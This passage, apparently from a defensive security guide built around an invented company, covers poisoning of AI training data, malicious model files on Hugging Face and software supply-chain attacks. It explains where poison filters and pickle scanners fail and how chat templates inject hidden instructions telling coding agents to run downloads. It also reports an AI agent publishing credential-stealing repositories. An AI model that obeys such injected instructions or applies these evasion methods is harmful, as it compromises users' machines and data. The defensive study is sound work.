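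In these experiments, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which was also 40% poisoned. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned. The company's 2,000 generated examples make up only 4% of its data, which seems reassuring by comparison.

Screening is less reassuring if the poison has a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can make hidden poison stronger. They took 5,000 number lists that a model instructed to answer in German had written for a user named Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the poisoned lists made up less than 5% of the mixture, but the model answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and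 never answered other users in German.

Their explanation is that training only on the poisoned lists gives a model no evidence of whether the trait goes with the name or with the task. The clean lists involve the same task without the name or the trait, so adding them makes the name the distinguishing feature. Unrelated clean data alone did not have this effect. A trial run on only the suspicious part of a dataset can therefore make that part look harmless when it is not, so the company should run such trials on the full mixture.

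### What the filters catch

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that are applied to the data before training. They tested the main ones on a standard backdoor dataset with a rare trigger word, and then on their own poisoned data. The table combines their results with those of Graf and colleagues.

| Method | What it does | Measured performance | Poison it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source filtering | Accepts known sources and gives less weight to anonymous text | Graf and colleagues propose it for pages with open comment forms but did not test it | Anything from a trusted source, such as a bribed contractor |
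| Deduplication | Removes repeated documents | Did not change how many planted comments survived filtering | Poison whose wording varies |
| Anomaly detection | Flags unusual words or statistical outliers | Word counts caught 100% of the standard backdoor and at most 5.4% of Phantom Transfer | Ordinary wording and ordinary triggers, such as a file path |
| Model-based classifiers | Have a model judge each example | A language model caught 100% of the standard backdoor and at most 5.8% of Phantom Transfer | Examples that are harmless when read one at a time |
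| Influence methods | Estimate which training examples contributed most to a given output | Not among the 11 defences | A backdoor whose output nobody has seen yet |
| Human review | Has people read the examples | No formal test; the researchers thought their own poisoned samples looked benign | Subtle poison, and everything outside the sample |

Catching 5% of the poison is no better than chance, since on a clean dataset the word-count filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the language model 7.8%. Telling the language model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was barely improved the detection rates. The researchers also had another model reword every answer, but a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the pro-Catholic data still named Catholicism as its favourite in 44% of tests, down from 64%. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped only one of four attacks.

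The filters that developers already use to improve data quality can't replace screening for poison. In Graf and colleagues' test, simple rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages with planted comments, language checks let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of the rest. Together, the three steps removed about 94% of pages with planted comments and about 93% of pages with their original comments, so they weren't particularly able to detect poison.

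False alarms limit what even a good detector can do. Suppose the company's data contains 250 bad examples, and a language model catches all of them but also flags 7.8% of the clean ones. It would flag about 4,130 examples, of which 6% are bad. At a minute each, one person could read them in 69 hours. In a pretraining set of 100 million documents with 250 bad ones, the same detector would flag 7.8 million. The developer could delete them all unread, but would lose a lot of good and possibly unusual text.

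Influence methods are probably more useful after something has gone wrong. If the assistant recommends an unsafe download, the company can use them to look for the training examples that contributed to the recommendation. The calculation is much more practical for 50,000 examples than for a pretraining set. It will be less informative when thousands of examples each contribute a little, as in subliminal learning.

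Simple filters are still worth running because they take little effort and make an attacker work harder. But a clean result means only that the data contains no crudely poisoned examples.

### How many examples to read

The value of reading a random sample depends on two numbers, the fraction of the dataset that people read (f) and the number of bad examples in it (k). Each bad example has a chance of 1 − f of escaping the sample, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one is

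1 − (1 − f)^k

| Dataset size | Bad examples | Examples read | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 250 | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 100 million | 250 | 1.2 million | 95% |
| 50,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 50,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 64% |
| 50,000 | 50 | 2,900 | 95% |

Reading a sample of pretraining data is almost useless for finding poison. At a minute per document, one person would need about 20,000 hours, or ten years of work, to have a 95% chance of finding a single poisoned document, and the other 249 would remain. Reading a sample is still worthwhile for judging general quality. To keep poison out, a developer has to rely on choosing its sources and on automated filters, and should assume that some poison will get through. Hu and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting what a finished agent can do, for example by requiring a person to confirm risky commands.

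Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to screen by reading a sample of the examples, but a sample of 1,000 may be too small. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work. If a dataset contained 50, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about a third of the time. Reading 2,900 examples is a better target and takes roughly 48 hours.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad example they read. If they notice only one in ten, their chance of catching at least one of 250 bad examples by reading a sample of 1,000 falls from 99% to 39%. Against an attack like Phantom Transfer, the chance may be close to zero, however many examples they read. Reviewers will do better if they know what to look for, such as odd phrases that recur across unrelated questions, or answers that recommend a particular product or download.

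The company can also read some sources more closely than others. Outsiders wrote the contractor's 4,000 examples specifically for this dataset, and one person could read all of them in about 67 hours. For the other sources, the company could read everything the filters flag plus a random 6% of the rest. If a reviewer finds one planted example, the company should assume there are more, remove everything from the same worker, account or website, and search the remaining data for the same phrase before training starts.

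## Taking in models and datasets made by others

Screening the 50,000 examples does not protect the invented company from its largest input, the 140 GB base model, which it downloads from someone else's account on a model hub. Some model files contain code as well as numbers, and opening one can run an attacker's program before the model is even used. Some datasets carry the same risk.

### How opening a file runs code

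*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides serialisation formats, which are ways of writing a model to disk, into data-based and code-based ones. A data-based file can hold only what a fixed layout allows, such as numbers and their labels. A code-based file holds instructions for rebuilding the model. The most common code-based format is pickle, and a pickle file is in effect a program for a simple machine inside Python. The machine reads one instruction at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack. In a harmless model, a typical sequence of instructions puts some values on the stack, imports the function that builds a table of numbers, and calls that function with those values.

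The import instruction accepts the name of any function that Python can find on the computer, including functions that delete files or start other programs. The call instruction then runs it. An attacker can make a harmless file malicious by changing little more than a function's name and the values passed to it. Qin and colleagues also describe instructions that alter existing objects, which an attacker can use to change a lookup table that Python uses later in the loading, so that no import instruction openly names the dangerous function. All this happens while the file loads, so inspecting the model afterwards is too late to prevent the attack.

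Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default opened pickle files in a restricted mode that permits only functions on an approved list. This is much safer, but it also blocks harmless models that use other functions. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) found that the mode blocked 54 of 3,000 popular text-generation models. Some publishers tell users to switch it off, which removes the protection entirely. Pradhan and colleagues also got 961 of 1,000 malicious models past the restricted mode by replacing one of the approved functions on the victim's computer. Their attack works only if the victim has installed the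 attacker's software package, so it is partly a problem of ordinary package security.

A repository can also contain Python files. Hugging Face's Transformers library has built-in code for common model designs, but a new design needs its own code, which the publisher puts in the repository and names in the configuration file. Transformers is supposed to run this code only if the user turns on the setting trust_remote_code. The code then runs with all the user's privileges and starts before any weights load, so the format of the weights gives no protection. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied this practice across several model-sharing platforms in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* and noted a similar setting, trust_repo.

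On 4 June 2026 the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let a configuration file run code even with trust_remote_code off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026).

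In July another security company, Zafran, published three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and similar models. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, explains that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. In one case the library made two requests about 0.3 seconds apart, so an attacker who changed the configuration in between could pass the check with a clean version and run code from the altered one. Hugging Face had fixed the Diffusers flaws on 1 May, in version 0.38.0. Zafran also found a similar flaw in Transformers, the library the invented company would use.

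GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, is data-based, but a GGUF file usually includes a small program called a chat template. The template turns a conversation into the exact text that the model reads, for instance by marking who wrote each message. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that software written in C++, such as llama.cpp, runs the template in a restricted engine that keeps it from reaching the operating system. The template can still add text to the conversation that never appears in the chat window. Even if the weights are genuine, a hidden instruction might make the model open every answer with a command for the user to run, or direct an agent to download a program. Models in other formats have the same kind of template in a separate file.

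Datasets can contain code too. Some older datasets on Hugging Face include a Python loading script, which fetches and unpacks the data but can also run any other Python code. Hugging Face removed support for these scripts from its Datasets library in 2025, but older versions of the library still run them. A dataset can also exploit a flaw in the software that processes it. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code inside Hugging Face's systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

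### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each table of numbers. The numbers follow, and there is nothing for the loader to execute. Düzgün points out that the loader also rejects a file if the listed tables do not exactly fill the space after the header, so an attacker cannot append a program to the end. GGUF files can carry such an addition, because the software that runs them ignores anything after the last table.

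Malicious changes to a model's weights are as dangerous in safetensors as in any other format, so converting a pickle model to safetensors removes its executable instructions but keeps any backdoor in its weights. An attacker can also hide a program in the least significant digits of the weights, as researchers showed in 2021, though other software would have to extract and run it.

Safetensors also covers only the weights. The configuration, the chat template and any Python files are stored separately in the repository and carry the risks described above. Many publishers offer both pickle and safetensors copies of the same model, and a loader may open the pickle copy unless it is configured to use the safetensors one. The company can avoid this by not downloading the pickle files.

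### Malicious repositories found in 2026

Several of the year's attackers used familiar names. In May, HiddenLayer found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter under an account called Open-OSS. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the page matched OpenAI's text almost word for word and that a script downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers. The repository was among the most popular on Hugging Face and had more than 200,000 downloads by the time the site removed it.

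Pluto Security reported a more persistent campaign in October. Seven accounts published 31 malicious repositories disguised as small test versions of the open-weight model Qwen2, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software. The script ran if the user had turned on trust_remote_code. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet received only about $5,000, but some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the victim's server.

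The number of victims is unknown in both cases because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and automated systems may fetch the same model many times. But the counts show that popularity is poor evidence of safety. File size can be a better clue. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes another fake Qwen2 model that consisted of a single 10.2 KB pickle file, which is too small to hold a language model. The file gave the attacker remote control.

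A repository can also turn harmful after a user has checked it. On 26 November Düzgün, who runs the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two came from the account Mir2k, which had attached a Windows remote-control program to the end of each GGUF file. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the chat templates were clean when Mir2k uploaded the models, but that on 26 November Mir2k replaced them with templates that made the model begin each answer with a command to extract and start the hidden program. A company that reviewed a model on the 25th and downloaded it by name on the 27th would have received a different version from the one it approved.

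The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted coding agents. Whenever the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Hugging Face has since disabled all five, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*.

Düzgün recognised harmful templates and hidden bytes in five repositories, but this count does not estimate how many contain malicious Python code or altered weights. Two research teams that loaded models and monitored their behaviour found higher rates. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face over six weeks in spring 2026, or about one in 2,600. They describe two as real-world malware. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026)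 reports 23 malicious models among 77,974, or about one in 3,400.

Attackers have also begun to automate this work. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises findings by JFrog, a company that supplies one of the scanners on Hugging Face. On 24 November, JFrog found an account that an AI agent was using to publish credential-stealing repositories. The agent uploaded a fake Llama model and tested it on its own machine 14 seconds later, which exposed its operator's API key and database password. Five hours later it published a repository with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog knew of no real victims. The malicious code sent stolen data to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face, so a firewall that allowed all traffic to the hub would not have stopped it.

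Security vendors made many of these discoveries and have an interest in publicising them. HiddenLayer and JFrog sell model scanning, and Düzgün publishes a free scanner for GGUF files. The individual cases are still credible because the reports name repositories that Hugging Face then removed. Claims about how widespread the problem is, or which product would have caught it, deserve more caution.

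In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that when someone deletes a Hugging Face account, another person can register the same name and publish models at the old addresses. Software that still requests a model by its old name then downloads the new owner's files. As with expired domains in old image datasets, the user can receive different files without changing any code.

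### Why scanning alone fails

Suppose a scanner catches every malicious repository and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. On the 3,273,389 repositories in Düzgün's scan, it would flag the five malicious ones and about 3,273 clean ones, so roughly one alert in 650 would be correct. At ten minutes per alert, one person would need about 14 weeks to check them all.

False alarms are mainly a problem for the hub. A company that takes in 40 models a year would see one about every 25 years at that rate, and could afford to investigate it thoroughly. It has more to fear from attacks that the scanner misses. Real scanners also raise far more false alarms than 0.1%. Ali and Case compared seven tools on 84 malicious files and 252 clean ones:

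| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Clean files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Looks for forbidden functions | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Looks for forbidden functions and for unknown ones | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Looks for forbidden functions and known weaknesses | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling | Flags functions outside an approved list | 82 | 252 |
| PickleBall | Permits only the functions that the model's library needs for loading | 0 | 51 |
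| DynaHug | Runs the model and compares its behaviour with that of clean models | 0 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches for harmful actions | 37 | 0 |

Ali and Case, who built ModelShield, do not count any of its 37 misses as a classification error, because it reported every harmful action it observed. In 23 cases the hidden code ran but did only things they regard as harmless, such as printing a message. A company deciding whether to accept a download should be stricter, because a model that prints an unexpected message while loading has run someone else's code. Nine other files needed Windows or packages that the test machine lacked. A tool that works by running models can miss actions that would happen only on a different computer.

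The ranking of the tools depends heavily on the test. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. ModelShield had found these models, so the sample leaves out any that it missed. Fickling did badly in the table partly because it could not read the archives in which PyTorch wraps pickle files. In Pradhan and colleagues' tests, Fickling flagged all 3,000 malicious files but also 2,834 of 3,000 clean ones, so its alerts barely distinguished between the two.

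A scan that does not finish can look like a pass. In *Beyond F1* (2026), ModelScan raised no false alarms on 65 groups of clean files, but it did not finish scanning 20 of them. Hugging Face's own labels often leave the decision to the user. Qin and colleagues found results for 8,859 pickle files, of which 2,998 were labelled "caution". A team that sees this label on about a third of files will probably start to ignore it.

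Lists of forbidden functions are weak because Python usually offers several ways to do the same thing. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a test file that overwrote other files using a less common part of Python's standard library. ModelScan accepted the file because its list did not include those functions. A scanner also has to find a pickle before it can check it. Model libraries open pickles inside many kinds of archive and compressed file, and a scanner cannot check the contents of a kind it cannot unpack. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) describes tests of attacks that exploit both weaknesses against four scanners, two of them in use on Hugging Face. Most of the scanners missed all or nearly all of the attacks that substituted other functions for forbidden ones.

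Scanner developers add new functions to their lists after each such study, and researchers then find others. In 2026, PickleScan and ModelScan both missed all 3,000 malicious files from Pradhan and colleagues, although these attacks also required an extra package or file on the victim's computer. One variant passed every scanner on Hugging Face.

Qin and colleagues propose judging how a file uses a function instead of looking only at the function's name. Their scanner follows the pickle machine step by step without running the dangerous instructions, then analyses the context of each one. It caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 clean ones. PickleScan had wrongly flagged 177 of 706 clean models in an earlier part of the study. This looks like the right direction, but the same team built the scanner and the test set, so somebody else should repeat the comparison.

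Even a perfect pickle scanner would have missed most of the campaigns above. The mining script was ordinary Python code, and the Protect AI and JFrog scanners on Hugging Face, which looked for known malware and dangerous formats, did not detect it. Mir2k's harmful text was in a template and was added after the models first appeared. None of these tools can detect whether somebody has trained the weights to misbehave.

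### Warnings that do not reach the developer

When a scanner does flag a model, developers often use it anyway. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 code repositories. Developers had also fine-tuned 136 of them into 419 further models, and the database had flagged only 43 of those.

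A flagged model is not necessarily malicious, because the database also includes models with risky features that nobody has exploited. The most referenced model was one that Hugging Face publishes for automated testing. The figures therefore overstate the immediate danger, but Nguyen and colleagues found more worrying problems in the code. In 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, they found no recurring pattern that included a check of the model's hash or origin. In 261 places, developers had omitted or disabled an available protection against unsafe pickle loading, and in 48 they had turned on trust_remote_code.

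Nguyen and colleagues compare model libraries with ordinary software packages, where tools warn developers about known flaws and can tie a package name to a fixed hash. Model libraries have no equivalent that works by default. Hugging Face recommends specifying the exact version and reading any custom code, but its libraries don't require either, so a company has to build these checks into its own process.

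### An intake procedure for the base model

The fictional company can take its base model through seven steps before training starts. Each step covers some of the gaps the others leave.

| Step | What the company does | What this stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify the publisher | Follows the link from the maker's own website; checks that the weights add up to about 140 GB | Counterfeits and repositories without a model | Malicious files from the genuine account, if somebody has taken it over |
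| 2. Pin an exact revision | Records the revision's identifier and downloads only that revision | Later changes; a new owner of an old name | Anything harmful in that revision |
| 3. Allow only safe formats | Takes safetensors weights, configuration and tokenizer; refuses pickle and Python files; uses a chat template that staff have read | Code that runs by design when the model loads; hidden instructions in the template | Flaws in the loading library; altered weights |
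| 4. Isolate | Opens the files only on a temporary machine with no network, passwords or customer data | Theft and remote control, if code runs despite step 3 | Code that does nothing until it reaches another machine; altered weights |
| 5. Scan | Runs two different scanners before the first load; treats an unfinished scan as a failure | Known malware and careless attacks | New techniques; altered weights |
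| 6. Test | Compares scores with the published ones; reads answers to the company's own questions | A damaged or substituted model; obvious bad behaviour | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the tests |
| 7. Copy to an internal registry | Stores the approved files with their hashes; blocks training machines from using the hub directly | Unreviewed downloads; loss of the model if the publisher withdraws it | Changes by somebody who can write to the registry |

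Searching the hub is a bad way to begin the first step, because the results can include counterfeits. If the publisher signs its releases, the company should check the signature too. It should also look up which model the base model was derived from, since a familiar publisher may have fine-tuned a model made by someone the company doesn't know.

The identifier in the second step is a long code that Hugging Face's version-control system calculates from the repository's contents and history, so any change produces a different one. Unless the user pins a revision by giving its identifier, the libraries fetch the newest one. Anyone who had approved and pinned the earlier revision would not have received Mir2k's new templates, but would still have had the dormant program on disk. Pinning also protects against re-registered names, because the new owner's repository doesn't contain the old revision,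 so the download fails. It should also remove the risk created by the 0.3-second gap in Diffusers, since both requests then return the same configuration.

Isolation works best with two machines. One downloads the files from the hub but never opens them. The other opens them and has no network connection, not even to Hugging Face, because the agent in JFrog's report sent stolen data through the hub. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs at least two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, so the company will probably rent the second machine for a day and erase it afterwards. For servers that have to fetch models regularly, ThreatRoundup advises allowing downloads from the hub and blocking uploads to it.

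Some models will not pass the third step without changes. If the base model needs custom code, a programmer can read the Python files in the pinned revision and copy them into the company's own code, so that every later change goes through the usual review. If the weights are available only in pickle format, the company can load them on the isolated machine in PyTorch's restricted mode and save them as safetensors. If the file won't load in restricted mode, the company would do better to choose another model than to turn off the protection.

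During testing, staff should print the full text the model receives in a few conversations. If a template contains a hidden instruction, it will appear there as text that nobody typed. The company should also keep the test results to compare with those of the fine-tuned model.

Outside datasets can go through the same steps with small changes. The company accepts only plain formats such as CSV, JSON or Parquet, refuses loading scripts, and converts the files on the isolated machine in case one of them exploits a flaw in the software that reads it. The company should also turn on full verification in the Datasets library. Nguyen and colleagues note that the default setting skips checksums to save time, so a damaged or altered file could go unnoticed.

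Most of the automated steps are quick. At one gigabit per second, the 140 GB download takes about 19 minutes, and computing the hashes takes a few minutes more. Reading the template, investigating alerts and judging the test answers might take a day or two of staff time. The company has to repeat this work for each newer revision of the model it wants, because approval applies only to the files somebody has checked.

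## Controlling third-party code and AI-written code

The software that loads the approved base model also comes from outside the company, and it changes far more often than the model. A training run depends on the operating system and the drivers that let it use the GPUs. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its chips, and NCCL, which passes data between GPUs, run on top of these. PyTorch relies on both, and the training script relies on PyTorch and many smaller packages. Most of this software is packaged in a container image. A build service, such as GitHub Actions, assembles the image, runs the tests and publishes the result.

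Most of these packages are indirect dependencies that nobody on the team chose. Cesarano and Monperrus's reference stack declares 4,664 direct dependencies, fewer than half the number of packages it draws in. The contents of a container image are even harder to list, because one image may build on several others and no single file covers them all. When NVIDIA updates a base image shared by training jobs and finished services, the software under both changes at the same time. Packages can also bring in models. Nguyen and colleagues traced flagged models into 185 software packages.

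### How one bad package reaches the weights

Most Python software comes from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. A package can run code when somebody installs it, when a program imports it or, if it adds a startup file, every time Python starts on that machine. The code has the same access as the person or job that ran Python. On a training machine, that often includes keys to cloud storage and a token for the model hub, which malware can copy and send out within seconds.

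The attacker can then download the weights directly from cloud storage. The 140 GB of weights never pass through the training machine, so an alert on that machine's outbound traffic would not go off. If one of the stolen keys allows publishing, the attacker can also put the malware into the company's own packages, steal more keys from the users of those packages and repeat the process. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this cycle. Build services are especially attractive targets because, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, they hold keys to package registries, model registries and production machines.

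### Two attacks before 2026

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly version, an experimental build with the latest changes, depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip, the standard installer, installed the PyPI copy by default. PyTorch told everyone who had installed the nightly version on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December to remove it immediately. The stable version was safe. According to SecurityWeek, the maintainers renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package under the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could take that name. Users could have protected themselves by checking the package against a known hash, or by installing only from a server that never falls back on PyPI.

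In December 2024, attackers compromised ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, through its build process. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook attributes the attack to script injection in GitHub Actions. Build scripts sometimes copy details of a proposed change, such as its title, into a command. If an outsider writes a command in the title, the build service may run it with the project's credentials. PyPI advises maintainers to avoid build triggers that outsiders can set off, and to pass the details of a proposed change to the script as plain data.

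### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface, is installed 15 to 20 million times a week. The March attack began in another project, Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that on 19 March the attackers changed the version labels of Trivy's GitHub component to point to a malicious release. Projects that requested a version by its label then received the attackers' code, which in LiteLLM's case exposed the token that allowed publishing on PyPI.

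On 24 March the attackers used the token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The first stole credentials when a program imported the infected part of the library. The second added a startup file, so installing it was enough to trigger the theft, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *24th March 2026*. The attackers made a mistake that helped to expose the attack. Each time Python started, the malware launched another copy of Python, which launched another, until one user's computer ran out of memory. That user traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the findings.

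PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counted more than 119,000 downloads. Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*, had put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is safer to use because it comes from the site's own timeline, and a company that searched only 40 minutes of its logs could miss an infected machine.

The download count also shows how many users install whatever version is newest. At about 1,700 installations a minute, PyPI would expect roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes. Downloads of the malicious versions came to 46% of that number, in line with PyPI's estimate of 40–50%. Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official container image, which had pinned its dependencies, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

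### LiteLLM again in October

LiteLLM paused releases for a week after the March attack and, as LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes, rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments and short-lived credentials. Seven months later an attacker used the company's own pipeline to publish malware. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, sets out the sequence:

- On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The team quickly removed the file and noted that its keys needed revoking, but nobody revoked the master key.
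- On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token with which the agents proposed code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave control over every repository.
- The attacker then added scripts to internal repositories that made the build service send out its secrets. This produced the tokens of two engineers, among others.
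- The attacker tried to make the release program fetch its code from a malicious repository. When this change failed to win approval, the attacker switched off the restriction with the owner's token.
- On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The malicious version reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC and stayed available until 13:23. The container images remained up for almost another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reported that the security company Wiz estimated 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

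A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week, during a push for more frequent releases, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. Wang notes that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, though with more risk of being noticed.

Revoking the master key in May would have stopped this attack with almost no effort. The improvements made after March could not have stopped it, because the attacker did not need to steal the pipeline's publishing credentials. The pipeline used them as usual to publish code that the attacker had chosen, so the valid signature gave users no warning.

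### The controls and what they cost

The table compares six controls with the PyTorch and LiteLLM attacks.

| Control | Effect on these attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions with hashes | Protects anyone who had recorded the genuine files beforehand | Somebody has to approve every update |
| Internal mirror | Blocks the false torchtriton and any release that staff have not approved | A server to run and protect; developers wait for new packages |
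| Three-day waiting period | Blocks both LiteLLM attacks; blocks torchtriton only for its first three days | Security fixes arrive later |
| Isolated builds | Let the malware in, but leave it little to steal | Slower builds; errors are harder to investigate |
| Short-lived credentials | Could have made the tokens from March and October useless before the attackers used them | Setup work; some services do not support them |
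| Approval by a second person | Fails in October, because the attacker had two identities | Releases wait until two people are available |

A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies. PyPI warns that the common command pip freeze does not create one, because it records versions without hashes. The components of the build process also need to be identified by hash. A project that had identified Trivy's GitHub component by the hash of its code, instead of by a version label, would not have received the altered release.

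An internal mirror is a company server that holds approved packages. Build machines should install packages only from the mirror, and the mirror should not automatically fetch missing ones from PyPI, because a mirror that did so would have delivered the false torchtriton too. The company in the example might need a few hundred packages, which would cost little to store. But a developer who needs a new package in the evening may have to wait until the next day. If that happens often, people will look for ways around the mirror, so somebody has to answer requests quickly.

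For an isolated build, the company starts a temporary machine, gives it the lock file and access to the mirror, and deletes it afterwards. The machine holds no keys to the weights or customer data. Isolation protects only the build. A malicious startup file in the finished image will run again when training begins, so the training job also needs restricted network access and keys that open only the files it uses.

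Credentials that expire within an hour or so limit how long a thief can use them. LiteLLM's master key was still valid 136 days after it became public. PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature replaces stored tokens with short-lived publishing credentials on four build platforms, including GitHub and GitLab. An attacker who acts immediately can still use a short-lived credential, and one who controls the build can publish through it.

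Two-person approval works only if the system can verify that two people are present. In October, the system could verify only the presence of two tokens. The invented company should require each approver to touch a physical security key for every release. No single account, including the owner's, should be able to change the approval rule. At a minimum, the company should alert everyone when the rule changes.

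### Waiting for releases to age

PyPI suggests that users refuse any version less than three days old, which gives researchers and PyPI's staff time to find and remove malware. Both LiteLLM attacks were over within three hours, and telnyx, another package attacked in March, was on PyPI for 3 hours 42 minutes before it was quarantined. A three-day wait would have avoided these attacks, but the fake torchtriton stayed up for about five days over the Christmas holidays, so a user following the rule could still have installed it on December 29th. Waiting a week would have avoided all of them.

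Waiting a week before installing a new version works partly because other people don't wait. In March, the warning came from a user whose computer failed after they installed the new version. If everyone waited a week, a discovery like that might come a week later. Researchers who scan new uploads reduce this problem, and reports from trusted researchers now trigger an automatic quarantine, which is how PyPI dealt with telnyx. Nearly half of LiteLLM's installations also take the newest version, so there are still plenty of early users.

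The stronger objection is that a delay also holds back security fixes. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI has made this more dangerous, because an attacker can use a model to compare a new release with the old one and find the flaw it fixes. The company now assumes that attacks begin when a fix is released, not when the flaw is announced. A user who waits three days to update would then be running software with a flaw that attackers already know about.

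LiteLLM has tried releasing fixes for severe flaws privately first. On 6 October it finished a fix for a flaw that let outsiders become administrators of some customers' servers, and until 27 October it supplied the fix only through a private registry. Its engineers spent most of those three weeks building, testing and publishing every release twice and carrying fixes back to older versions. Reaching every affected customer was even harder and added a week. LiteLLM has since made the registry permanent. Customers with early access benefit, but everyone else still receives the fix at the same time as attackers. Hurrying out fixes can also weaken security. The malicious release of 21 October came during the three weeks of private release, after pressure to release often had led LiteLLM to relax its approval rule.

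PyPI recommends pairing the waiting period with a search for known vulnerabilities, so that urgent fixes can skip the wait. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt security updates by default. An attacker could exploit this exemption by making a malicious release look like an urgent fix, so a person should confirm the announcement and read the changes before using the release.

How long to wait should depend on who can reach the software. The company's customer assistant accepts messages from the internet, so its fixes should be installed on the day they appear, after that check. Its training machines accept no outside connections and open only approved files. An attacker can exploit few of their flaws from outside, while a malicious package could expose the weights and the customer data. A week's wait is better for those machines, except for fixes to flaws that an approved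 file could trigger.

### Packages that a model invents

AI agents now write most of the code at leading AI laboratories, and the invented company will probably use one to write its data-cleaning and training scripts. The Profile sets the same standard for this code as for human-written code, but agents make some mistakes that human programmers rarely do.

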